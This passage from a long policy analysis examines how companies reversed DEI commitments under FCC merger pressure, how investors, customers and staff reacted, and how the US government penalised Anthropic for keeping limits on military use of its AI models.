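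AT&T dropped some programs in early 2025, which Carr described as a start. The company was seeking approval for a $23 billion purchase from EchoStar when it sent him a letter on December 1 promising not to pursue DEI, according to Parisi (2025).

The FCC gave diversity changes the most prominence when it approved Charter's $34.5 billion purchase of Cox, another cable company. The headline of its announcement listed three benefits of the deal: rural networks, jobs and protection against "DEI discrimination" (FCC, 2026).

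AT&T, T-Mobile and Paramount each made a first set of changes to their diversity programs, then either had to offer more or had a merger partner offer more. A company that expects to need the same regulator's approval again can't count on one reversal being enough.

### Whether approval would have come anyway

In all five cases in the table, the company made its pledge in the last three days of the agency's review. If a pledge were equally likely to arrive on any day of a six-month review, the chance of it arriving in the last three days would be about 1 in 60. The timing is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests that the companies and the agency coordinated.

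Coordination doesn't prove that the FCC would have refused approval without a pledge. The agency might have held back a finished decision until the letter arrived. Or a company might have put off an unpopular announcement until it learned that approval was coming. The day before Verizon sent its letter, Vestberg told a conference that he was spending much of his time preparing to integrate Frontier. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* (2025) suggested that the approval might already have been final by then.

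Review times are a better test. The FCC informally aims to finish merger reviews within 180 days. It took 189 days for Verizon and 175 for Charter, whose review included a government shutdown, counting from the day it accepted each application. Neither company got an unusually fast decision. Reports differ on whether Verizon's approval was delayed. Communications Daily's *Ivey Says Carr Abusing FCC's Power in Pushing Companies to Scrap DEI* (2025) described the FCC as holding up the deal while Carr sought assurances on DEI, but an earlier Communications Daily article (2025) described the approval as relatively quick. The approval came only nine days after the 180-day target, so any delay over DEI was probably short.

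The ideal comparison would be a similar deal from the same period in which the buyer kept its diversity programs. There doesn't seem to be one, because almost every applicant made the same concession. Fierce Network's coverage of the Charter deal lists the large telecom acquisitions whose buyers Carr pressured over DEI, and they include deals by all three national wireless carriers.

The closest candidate is Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, which merged two owners of local television stations. The FCC accepted the application on December 1, 2025, according to Carr (2026), an April letter to the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Nexstar-TEGNA Deal Sails Through Carr’s FCC in a Speedy 121 Days* reported that approval took 121 days and required only a few minor concessions from Nexstar. Verizon's and Charter's approvals each took about two months longer. If Nexstar made no diversity pledge, its approval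 would suggest that a pledge was neither necessary nor especially helpful. But one deal is weak evidence, and television mergers raise different questions, such as how many stations one company may own.

This evidence suggests that the FCC would probably have approved most of these deals under ordinary rules, but that under Carr it was unlikely to approve them while the companies openly kept their diversity programs.

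### A benefit or the end of a threat

To an outsider, removing a threat looks the same as giving a reward. Suppose a merger is worth $1 billion to the buyer and normally has a 95% chance of approval. The chairman then threatens to block mergers by companies with DEI programs, and the chance falls to 60% for a buyer that keeps them. Ending the programs raises the merger's expected value from $600 million to $950 million.

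Now suppose the merger would normally have a 60% chance of approval, and the government offers to raise it to 95% for any buyer that drops DEI. The buyer again gains $350 million by agreeing. In both cases an observer sees a pledge followed by an approval, but the second company ends up better off than before the government got involved, while the first only gets back what the threat took away.

Whether the government is making a threat or offering a reward makes no difference to a company with a deal pending, because the $350 million has the same effect on the gain from reversing in the formula introduced earlier. But the two policies affect other people differently. The government can easily withdraw a threat, since it only has to approve a merger it had no other reason to block. To give a reward, it must approve a merger it would otherwise have rejected, which could leave customers with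 higher prices or worse service. Companies would also welcome a reward and might volunteer for it, whereas most would rather the threat had never existed.

Verizon's approval looks much more like the removal of a threat. Nobody formally opposed the merger, the FCC's staff found no likely harm in it, and the chairman himself had created the main obstacle.

Charter's case is less clear because its merger faced opposition. The consumer group Public Knowledge and three other organizations petitioned the FCC to deny the merger, arguing that it would undermine broadband competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge complained that the FCC had not imposed conditions on data caps and interconnection like those it attached to Charter's purchase of Time Warner Cable in 2016. He said that an agency that calls every voluntary promise "firm and definite" turns merger review into "a formality." Charter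 may have received some leniency in return for its pledges. But the FCC also found that cable companies faced more competition than in 2016, and a Republican commission might have imposed fewer conditions anyway.

### Carr's argument and Gomez's objection

Carr says he was enforcing the law. In a June 2026 letter to members of Congress, he wrote that Congress had told the FCC to regulate communications "without discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" (Carr, 2026). The agency also has its own equal employment rules. Carr argues that if a company discriminates against its workers, the FCC can't find that letting it take over more licenses serves the public interest.

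Considering diversity in these reviews has some precedent. Bloomberg Government reports that under Biden the agency viewed promoting diversity favorably when evaluating mergers. Carr reversed that preference and appears to have enforced his own far more aggressively.

Carr's legal argument has two weaknesses. The words he quotes come from the opening section of the Communications Act, which is about making communications services available to everyone without discrimination, and they do not mention hiring. The employment rules are a firmer basis, but a company breaks them only if it discriminates, and the FCC never found that Verizon had. In the approval order, the agency saw no reason to question Verizon's character or other qualifications to hold licenses. At a House hearing, Representative Glenn Ivey, a Democrat, asked Carr whether he had reviewed any specific allegations against Verizon,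 such as court cases or EEOC complaints, before writing to the company.

Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, objected first that three bureau chiefs had approved the Verizon deal without a vote by the commissioners. She wrote that a transaction of that size needed a full vote and should not be decided "in backroom deals." The commission had two Republicans and two Democrats at the time, so a vote could have ended in a tie. The commissioners did vote on Skydance's merger, approving it two to one over Gomez's dissent, but the staff approved Charter's.

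She also objected to the policy itself, calling the pressure on companies to end their DEI programs "sinister," according to Communications Daily's *Gomez Criticizes FCC Order Approving Verizon/Frontier* (2025). After the Charter approval, she wrote that DEI discrimination "is a myth." That goes too far as a description of the law, because courts have ruled against some programs that exclude people by race. She made a stronger argument to Disney in May 2026, when she said that neither the law nor the FCC's rules give the agency control over a company's internal decisions.

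Carr's case is strongest against practices that courts might find unlawful, such as bonuses tied to workforce demographics. It is much weaker against the outside surveys and website wording that Verizon also gave up, and an agency that makes approval depend on deleting the word "diversity" is regulating lawful speech.

Paul Goodman, a lawyer at the Center for Accessible Technology, which also petitioned against the Charter merger, told Morse that companies had "a very strong legal case" against the FCC. None of the companies in the table sued, probably because a lawsuit could have delayed a merger for years. Their failure to sue is therefore weak evidence that Carr was right about the law.

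### How common official favors were

About half a dozen companies visibly exchanged their diversity programs for government approval, which they all needed from the same agency. Guynn's list of companies that cut back on DEI is several times as long.

Most of the best-known companies that reversed had no merger awaiting FCC approval. Tractor Supply and the others that reversed before the election could not have expected the Biden administration to reward them. Walmart, McDonald's and Target reversed later and received no visible favor either. USA TODAY's *Are the FCC's DEI probes an abuse of power?* (2026) describes McDonald's and Meta as among dozens of companies that changed or scrapped programs to avoid the administration's attention. If so, they wanted the government to leave them alone, and researchers would have no announcement to count if it did.

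Ending diversity programs did not reliably protect companies from federal legal action. The Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial in an antitrust case in April 2025, three months after the company closed its DEI team. Accenture and Deloitte still had to settle with the Justice Department after dropping their diversity goals or programs.

There is also no clear example of a company that lost a federal approval because it kept its diversity programs. Neither Costco nor Delta, which publicly defended theirs, had a large merger before the FCC. The companies that did have one gave in before the agency had to decide whether to carry out its threat, so, as with audience costs, there was no punishment to observe.

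Disney comes closest to an example of punishment. Carr opened an investigation into its DEI practices in March 2025, and in 2026 the FCC ordered a review of the broadcast licenses of Disney's ABC stations, years ahead of schedule. Carr attributed the review to the DEI investigation. But the order came one day after Trump and his wife demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about her, so DEI may have been a pretext. As of June 2026 the FCC had made no final decision on the discrimination claims, and Disney still had its licenses.

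## How investors, customers and staff responded

Few of the companies that dropped diversity programs got a visible favor from the government in return. Whether the rest benefited depended largely on how investors, customers and staff reacted. The best evidence is about investors, because share prices are public and respond quickly to news.

### What happened to share prices and revenue after the 2025 order

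In August 2026, Hanna Folsz of Stanford and Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley published "Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI." They compared S&P 500 companies that kept their diversity programs after Executive Order 14173 with those that did not, and found no meaningful difference in stock returns or revenue.

It was hard to tell which companies had kept their programs. Grumbach told HR Dive that executives sometimes contradict themselves and that a company may rename a program without changing it. The researchers therefore classified companies in four ways, using executives' statements, annual reports, shareholder votes on DEI proposals, and DEI Watch, a database run by an activist group. According to The Emancipator (2026), 395 of the 500 companies had some form of DEI in 2024, and 215 had programs with real rules and procedures. Only 54 kept their programs after the order.

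That is a much stricter count than most. Most S&P 500 companies still disclosed something about diversity in early 2025, so the 54 are presumably those that visibly stood by their programs. In HRD's *Companies that kept DEI policies performed as well*, David Glasgow, who runs New York University's Meltzer Center, described many companies as in "the messy middle," keeping some things and deleting or renaming others. Any method that sorts such companies into two groups will misplace some of them, making a real difference between the groups harder to detect. Shareholder votes are an especially rough guide, since Apple removed diversity criteria for its directors even though its investors voted down an anti-DEI proposal.

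The main measure was the abnormal return, the difference between a stock's actual return and the return expected from the market and similar firms. Suppose a retailer keeps its diversity program and its stock rises 4%, while retailers of the same size rise 3%. Its abnormal return is 1 percentage point. If a bank drops its program and its stock rises 6% while similar banks rise 5.5%, its abnormal return is only half a point. Without this adjustment, a good year for banks would look like a reward for dropping diversity programs.

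Folsz and Grumbach looked at company performance before and after the order. Returns were "indistinguishable" between companies that kept DEI and those that didn't, as ESG Dive reports, and in some analyses the companies that kept it were slightly ahead. Those companies also did better in the first days after the order, according to HRD. The average effect on revenue across all versions of the analysis was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. That average could come from estimates that were all close to zero or from larger positive and negative ones that canceled out.

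Press coverage gave these results without margins of error, but a rough calculation suggests how wide they could be. If large companies' abnormal returns over a year have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 percentage points, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points between the average for 54 companies and the average for the other 446. Over five trading days, the equivalent gap is about 1 point. A study of this size can therefore rule out a very large penalty for keeping DEI, but not one of 2% or 3% over a year, which would be $2 billion or $3 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

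### Why companies may still have gained by reversing

In a statement quoted by ESG Dive, Grumbach concluded from these results that large corporations appear to have "folded under pressure for no financial gain." The results may not support so strong a conclusion, because the companies chose whether to reverse, probably with their own risks in mind.

Suppose ten companies would each lose 5% of their value if they kept their diversity programs, because officials would block a merger or cancel a contract. Ten other companies would lose nothing by keeping theirs. If the first ten reverse and the other ten don't, no company loses value. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though reversing saved each of the first ten 5% of its value.

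Grumbach told HR Brew that the team did a lot of statistical work to isolate "the actual causal effect" of keeping DEI, including comparing each company with similar ones (*Anti-DEI activists warned ‘go woke, go broke,’ but the data says otherwise*). Matching companies by size and industry removes some of the bias, but some remains because two phone companies of the same size can differ greatly in how much they need from the government in a given year. Verizon had a $20 billion purchase under FCC review, and the data don't show what it would have lost by keeping its programs.

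The companies' early stock returns are also hard to interpret. Google dropped its hiring targets in February 2025, and IBM dissolved its diversity team later that year, so investors in late January could only guess which companies would keep their DEI programs. The stocks of companies that depended on federal contracts may have fallen first, and that dependence may then have led those companies to drop DEI. If so, the companies that kept DEI would have had higher returns in the first days even if keeping it had no effect on their value.

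The administration's behavior supports Grumbach's view that companies were too fearful. The Emancipator reports that he and Folsz found no major regulatory retaliation, apart from threats, against companies that kept DEI. He told HR Brew that the administration had not enforced its orders consistently. But this may partly be because the most exposed companies had already given in, as all the companies with large telecom mergers did. A board can also be right to avoid a risk that never materializes. Grumbach himself told HR Dive that in early 2025 "the fear in the boardrooms was legitimate."

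The study is better evidence about the cost of breaking a promise. Its title refers to companies that kept DEI, but its data imply that markets did not noticeably punish companies for dropping it either. If investors and customers had cared strongly about companies keeping their word, the companies that reversed should have done visibly worse. This probably understates the cost for a typical company, because companies with the most loyal pro-DEI customers had more reason to hold out. Even so, most of the companies that reversed could bear any losses that followed.

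### What investors did when Florida restricted diversity training

Investors' views of DEI are easier to isolate when they react to an event that companies did not choose. *Disagreeing on DEI* (Briscoe-Tran and Siegel, 2025) studied one such event, Florida's Stop WOKE Act, which Governor Ron DeSantis announced on December 15, 2021. The law barred employers from requiring training that promotes certain ideas, such as that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. It did not ban all DEI programs, but some lawyers and executives expected employers to avoid diversity training for fear of breaking the law. Earlier state laws of this kind had applied only to public institutions, so it was a surprise that this one covered private employers.

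The researchers took each company's return from one trading day before the announcement to three trading days after it, and subtracted the return of the market as a whole. They then compared companies with headquarters in Florida with companies elsewhere, using a sample of about 4,200. Their estimates imply these averages, before any adjustment for industry or size:

| Headquarters | Average abnormal return over five days | Florida companies' return minus this group's |
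|---|---|---|
| Florida | −1.17% | |
| Other Republican states | −0.43% | −0.74 points |
| Democratic states | +0.25% | −1.42 points |

Share prices of companies in other Republican states may have slipped because investors thought those states would copy the law. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel put the fall for Florida companies at 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the comparison. At the upper end, the average listed company in Florida lost about $65 million in value.

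Investors' reactions varied with how much they seemed to care about social issues, which the researchers estimated from the social ratings of the stocks they owned. Relative to similar companies elsewhere, Florida companies whose investors scored above the median fell by about 1.1 points, while those whose investors scored below it rose by about 0.4 points. Some investors apparently thought that less diversity training would make their companies more valuable.

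In August 2022 a federal judge blocked the part of the law that covered workplace training, and Florida companies' shares rose by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points relative to others, roughly undoing the original fall. This is the best evidence that investors were reacting to the law. All the affected companies were in one state, so other bad news for Florida in the week the law was proposed, such as the new wave of Covid spreading in December 2021, could have looked like an effect of the law. But unrelated news is unlikely to have pushed Florida stocks down when the law was proposed and up when a judge blocked it.

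The reason investors disliked the law is less clear. They may have valued diversity training, or worried about a state government more willing to interfere in business. Fear of interference does not easily explain the rise among companies with less socially minded investors. But it was probably part of the reason, because companies with more risk-averse investors fell further, and that effect was almost as large as that of social preferences.

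The evidence that investors expected DEI to raise profits weakened between drafts. The March draft of Briscoe-Tran and Siegel's *Do investors value DEI?* (2025) reported a stronger fall in industries where DEI is considered financially important. In the December estimates, the fall is, if anything, smaller in those industries. The gap between companies with less socially minded investors and the others is also much wider there, with the former rising about 2.9 points and the latter falling about 2.1. These last figures are uncertain because dividing one state's companies into four groups leaves few in each.

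Briscoe-Tran and Siegel also report that socially minded investors moved money out of Florida companies. That result is weaker than it looks because they compared holdings at the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. DeSantis announced the law about two weeks before the second date, so most of the trading in that period preceded the announcement.

### How the two studies fit together

Investors seem to have cared about DEI in Florida but not in the S&P 500, and company size explains a good part of the difference. The fall was 1.2 to 1.9 points among Florida companies with below-median assets, but 0.1 to 0.3 points among larger ones, mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel suggest that big companies operate in many states, which protects them from any one state's law. S&P 500 companies are among the largest in the country, and a study like Folsz and Grumbach's could not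 detect an effect of 0.2 points over five days.

The effect on investors also depends on whether companies can choose. If cutting diversity training would gain one company's investors 0.4% and lose another's 1.1%, a law that makes both companies cut it produces an average loss, as in Florida. If each company can decide for itself, the first cuts the training, the second keeps it, and neither company's investors lose. Comparing the two afterward would show a gap of only 0.4 points, even though the second company's investors would have lost 1.1% if it had copied the first. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel suggest that such differences may explain why some companies resisted political pressure and others didn't.

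Investors may also have changed their minds between 2021 and 2025. BlackRock and Vanguard had dropped their board diversity targets by then, and DEI had become more partisan.

Neither study separates the penalty for inconsistency from investors' reaction to the policy itself. Florida companies that stopped their training would have been obeying a law, so the fall in their share prices mostly reflects what investors thought of the policy and of the state. In the S&P 500 study, investors learned about the policy and the broken promise at the same time.

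### How shareholders voted

Costco shareholders rejected a proposal questioning the company's diversity program by a 98% margin, according to From Day One's *Companies that kept DEI policies have fared well new research finds*. In early 2025, Apple shareholders voted down a proposal to end the company's DEI efforts, and Trump then criticized Apple by name on social media. Grumbach told HRD that Apple's share price was slightly affected by the post that day but soon recovered.

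These votes were typical. In *Corporate America's anti-woke retreat is reaching its limits*, the lawyer Scott Curran reports that conservative activists filed 43 anti-DEI proposals in 2026 through May. The 22 that came to a vote won about 1% support on average. Proposals in favor of environmental and social measures did better, at about 13%, though support for many pro-DEI proposals was declining.

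The results are good evidence that few investors wanted to force companies to drop DEI, but weaker evidence that investors valued it. Shareholders usually follow the board's advice, and the boards of Costco and Apple had recommended voting against the proposals. Shareholders who think managers should set diversity policy would also vote no, and might equally accept it if those managers ended the program. That would explain why support for the proposals was so low even though investors in half of the Florida companies seemed to welcome a restriction on diversity training.

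The votes meant that shareholders were unlikely to punish a company for keeping its diversity commitments in 2025. An executive who dropped them could blame the law or the administration, but could not easily claim that shareholders had demanded it.

### Target and Costco

Target, which reversed its commitments, and Costco, which didn't, are the most widely cited comparison. After Target's reversal in January 2025, a boycott led mostly by Black churches and liberals began as a 30-day protest and lasted about a year, according to HR Dive and HRD. The Emancipator blames the boycott for weaker sales and a falling share price, and says Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, stepped down amid the backlash.

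Target's sales fell nearly 2%, to $104.78 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Target sales profits decline for another quarter but shares rise* (2026). By November 19, 2025, its shares had lost nearly 35% since the start of the year, according to Parameter's *Target TGT stock retailer plans 1 billion investment as sales continue decline*.

But Target was already struggling before the reversal. Its comparable sales, which cover established stores and websites, fell or barely grew in 11 of the 13 quarters to January 2026. Only four of the 13 came after the reversal, so at least seven of the nine before it were poor. The table shows year-on-year changes in comparable sales for selected quarters.

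| Quarter | Change in Target's comparable sales |
|---|---|
| **Before the reversal** | |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | −4.4% |
| February to April 2024 | −3.7% |
| May to July 2024 | +2.0% |
| August to October 2024 | +0.3% |
| **After the reversal** | |
| August to October 2025 | −2.7% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | −2.5% |
| February to April 2026 | +5.6% |
| May to July 2026 | +3.8% |
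| August to October 2026 | +5.6% |

Target's sales had started to recover in mid-2024 but worsened after the reversal, which is consistent with a boycott that did some damage. Sales growth fell by 3 percentage points between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. If the boycott caused the whole drop, it cost Target about $3 billion in sales over a year. It probably caused only part of it, because Target also had customers who were short of money and products that had lost some appeal. Target had angered conservatives with its Pride merchandise in 2023, so by 2025 activists on both sides had campaigned against it.

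A sustained fall in store visits starting in early 2025 would be much stronger evidence of the boycott's effect than the fall in sales, because people who join a boycott stop coming, while people short of money may come as often and buy less. The second pattern seems to fit Target before the reversal. In the autumn of 2024, customer traffic rose 2.4% but comparable sales rose only 0.3%, according to ABC News' *Target struggles in the third quarter despite price cuts*.

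Grumbach told HRD that spending shifted from Target to Costco, which had publicly defended its DEI program, but that this did not lead to a lasting difference in their stock performance. Target's shareholders did have a very bad 2025, so the claim depends on what counts as lasting. Costco could also have gained customers from Target that year even without a boycott, because the two businesses differ. Costco charges for membership and sells a lot of groceries in bulk, while Target has relied more on stylish clothes and home goods, which people can put off buying when prices rise.

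Target has since recovered. Net sales rose 7.1% in the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, the best result in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Target reports strongest quarterly sales gain in five years*). The company attributes this to new products, faster delivery and price cuts. Michael Fiddelke, who became chief executive in February, in March announced a multibillion-dollar investment plan. The October quarter was the third in a row in which Target beat expectations, though it may still find it hard to win back its reputation for affordable style (Reuters, 2026, *Target’s upbeat holiday outlook signals steady revival as apparel in focus*).

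Target's recovery is partly a rebound from a bad year. Comparable sales fell 2.7% and then rose 5.6%, which leaves them only about 2.7% higher than in the autumn of 2024, before adjusting for inflation. But Target recovered without publicly restoring its diversity goals. Either the boycott was never the main problem or many boycotters came back, and either way the penalty for the reversal was temporary.

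### Whether customers reacted along party lines

There is only limited evidence that people's views on DEI affect what they buy, although Democrats might be expected to punish companies for reversals and Republicans to reward them. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support DEI. *DEI Post Election Analysis* reports that 61% of employed American adults supported workplace DEI in 2024, but only 30% of Republican-leaning workers called it a good thing.

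Grumbach's revenue result is an average, so it can't show whether customers reacted. If Democrats and Republicans each account for half of a company's sales, and after a reversal Democrats spend 4% less and Republicans 4% more, revenue stays the same, just as it would if nobody reacted. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare companies whose customers lean toward different parties.

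Grumbach suspects that a company's customers do matter. He speculated that Apple could keep its policies more easily than Tractor Supply, according to Metro Weekly's *Keeping DEI Policies Didn’t Hurt Companies, Study Finds*. He also told HRD that liberals and liberal cities spend a lot, which gives a national brand a reason to worry about them even when conservatives control the government.

Boycotts are more visible than ordinary shopping decisions, but a few famous ones are a poor sample. In Grumbach's view, the 2023 campaign against Bud Light was the only conservative boycott that really hurt a company's sales. Joining it was unusually easy because drinkers could switch to another beer at the same price in the same store, while a household that buys food, medicine and clothes at Target has to change more of its habits to boycott it. The Bud Light campaign was also a reaction to a new promotion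 featuring a transgender influencer, so it provides little evidence about how customers respond to a broken promise.

Surveys in which people say they care about a company's values are even weaker evidence. Curran cites one by the public relations firm Edelman in which 64% of consumers said they chose brands partly because of their beliefs. If that many customers shopped that way, a reversal by a company as well known as Walmart or Target should have raised or lowered its revenue a great deal. People may sincerely prefer a company that shares their views and still buy whatever is cheap and close to home.

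Damage to a company's reputation could take longer to appear. In February 2025, *Companies that ax their DEI programs now could destroy their reputation* (Morse, 2025) reported on a study that warned of harm lasting years, but Trump had been in office for only a month, so this was a prediction. A later opinion piece, Fortune's *Anti DEI movement makes corporate diversity stronger* (2025), claims that companies that resisted attacks on DEI generally had higher reputation scores that year. Companies that people already admired may have found it easier to resist, so the scores don't establish that resisting improved their reputations.

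Chaudoin's trade experiment, described earlier, suggests that people with strong views on a policy react mainly to the policy and care less about a broken promise. That is plausible for shoppers too, but Chaudoin asked about governments and trade agreements. Researchers could test it directly by telling randomly chosen shoppers that a company had dropped a diversity promise, telling others that it had never made one, and recording what each group buys.

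### Staff morale and departures

Employees' responses are harder to study because companies rarely publish resignation rates or internal surveys. Employees also have more at stake than customers. Workers who joined a company partly for its diversity programs can lose a mentor or a likely promotion when the company ends those programs, but quitting in protest means giving up their salary.

The job-search site Resume.org surveyed companies that eliminated DEI programs after the 2024 election. Close to half reported lower morale and more than a third reported worse retention, according to NetNewsLedger's *Companies Say They Still Believe in Diversity. Their Hiring Practices Disagree*. Six in ten said they were hiring fewer workers from underrepresented groups, and nearly a third said they were promoting fewer.

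If these answers are accurate, ending the programs had real effects inside many companies, even though investors barely reacted. The hiring figure is also consistent with the steep fall in the share of new board seats going to women. But the survey relies on respondents' accounts of their own organizations and has no comparison with companies that kept their programs. Morale and retention could have fallen for other reasons, such as layoffs. The Fortune opinion piece says employee satisfaction at Target also dropped after the reversal, but sales were falling at the time, which may have worried staff more.

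There is better data on a related question, how investors and staff respond to diversity scandals. *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, the study of nearly 1,300 such scandals described earlier, found that share prices fell by about 0.7% when a scandal became public. Murray reports that morale also declined among women and people of color, and that more of them left.

A scandal, however, often involves an accusation that the company mistreated someone, which gives workers a more personal reason to leave than a reversal does. Ending a hiring goal may change nothing for current staff. The scandals also date from years when an unhappy employee could expect many other large companies to be promoting their diversity programs. By the middle of 2025, dozens of those companies had dropped theirs, so an employee who left over a reversal would have gained less by moving.

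## How the US government has treated AI developers that set safety limits

Investors and customers mostly did not punish companies for dropping diversity commitments, so for companies that needed something from the federal government, officials' reactions probably mattered most. Frontier AI developers also need a lot from the government. By December 2026, the Trump administration had used its power over contracts against one of them, Anthropic, in a dispute about how the military could use its models. The administration had also endorsed voluntary safety measures, and some of Trump's allies had told worried companies to slow themselves down.

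### What a frontier developer needs from Washington

Officials can use a benefit to influence a company only if they are free to withhold it. This works best when they can withhold it from that company without affecting its rivals.

| What the developer needs | How much discretion officials have | Have they used it to influence a developer's safety policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | A lot, since agencies can usually choose among vendors | Yes, against Anthropic in 2026 |
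| Permits for data centers | Some, but states and local governments issue many of the permits | No clear example |
| Licenses to export chips | A lot | No clear example |
| Merger and antitrust review | A lot over whom to investigate, less over the outcome | No clear example |
| Relief from state AI laws | Little, since only Congress can clearly override them | No clear example |

Trump has strongly supported data centers, and in July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of them. But data center developers also need approval from counties and states, which the president can't grant.

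Export licenses matter most to chipmakers such as Nvidia, though developers that rent computing power abroad also depend on them. In August 2025, after bargaining with officials over these licenses, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. The government did not ask for a change in any company's safety policy.

Antitrust officials have less power over a deal than the FCC had over Verizon's, because they normally have to convince a judge to block a merger. They can still delay a deal or start an expensive investigation.

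Developers also want relief from state laws, because they would rather follow one set of rules than many. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Any relief would help a developer's rivals just as much, so it would be a poor way to reward one company for ending a safety pause.

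### The push for faster AI and the order on "woke AI"

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up the administration's approach since then as "build faster, regulate less, beat China."

The dispute over diversity reached AI contracts in July 2025, when Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names DEI as a leading example of the ideology to exclude. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

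The order is fairly mild. It covers only what the government buys, and a vendor can meet some of its requirements by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. No agency has clearly used the order to make a developer weaken a safety rule. But it lets the government refuse to buy a model because of the values its developer trained into it. Developers use much the same methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests as to shape how it talks about race, so an official who objects to one could easily object to the other.

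In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in a memo to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which would prevent vendors from setting their own limits. In the memo's section on responsible AI, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism."

### What the Defense Department demanded from Anthropic

Most of the facts of the Anthropic dispute are uncontested. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes them in detail.

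Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy let them analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude or stop it from breaking these rules. The Defense Department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

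That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

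On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but added that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the rest of the government from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

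Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling." Conservatives had used the same words about corporate diversity programs, although this dispute had nothing to do with race or sex.

### The penalties and who gained from them

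Trump and Hegseth imposed four separate penalties, and the courts have treated them differently.

| Penalty | What it required | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | A California judge blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Companies that do business with the military must do none with Anthropic | The same judge struck it down |
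| Designation under a military procurement law | Anthropic can't supply national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | The Defense Department can exclude Anthropic's products from its work | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Agencies began to comply within hours. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," and the Treasury, the housing finance agency and the federal personnel office cut off access within days.

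The order to contractors was potentially the most damaging. Anthropic estimated that the penalties would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its own agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so nearly all of the pressure came from the effect on its other customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These are Anthropic's figures, but the government offered no evidence against them.

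Anthropic's work went to its rivals. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the switch was nearly complete.

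The rivals' gain is the closest thing to a reward in this dispute, but it is not clear that they got it by giving up safety limits. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on their own "safety layer." In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and wrote that the department disliked Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal, but if he was even partly right, a developer's political loyalties affected how officials treated its safety rules.

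Officials disagreed about whether to cut Anthropic off. In April the company offered government agencies its new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. White House officials talked with Amodei that month about working together. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

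### How other people responded

Unlike the telecom companies that gave up their diversity programs, Anthropic went to court, suing within ten days. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity, though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

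Investors do not seem to have abandoned Anthropic either. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute and argued that it therefore did not need a court's protection. The judge answered that her order had suspended most of the penalties since March. Demand for Anthropic's models was also growing for other reasons, so the valuation is weak evidence of whether investors approved of its stand.

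Briefs are also an unusual kind of support because they require very little of the people who sign them. Many of these groups were worried about government power in general rather than about autonomous weapons. The trade associations feared that the government could treat their own members the same way.

### Why two courts disagreed

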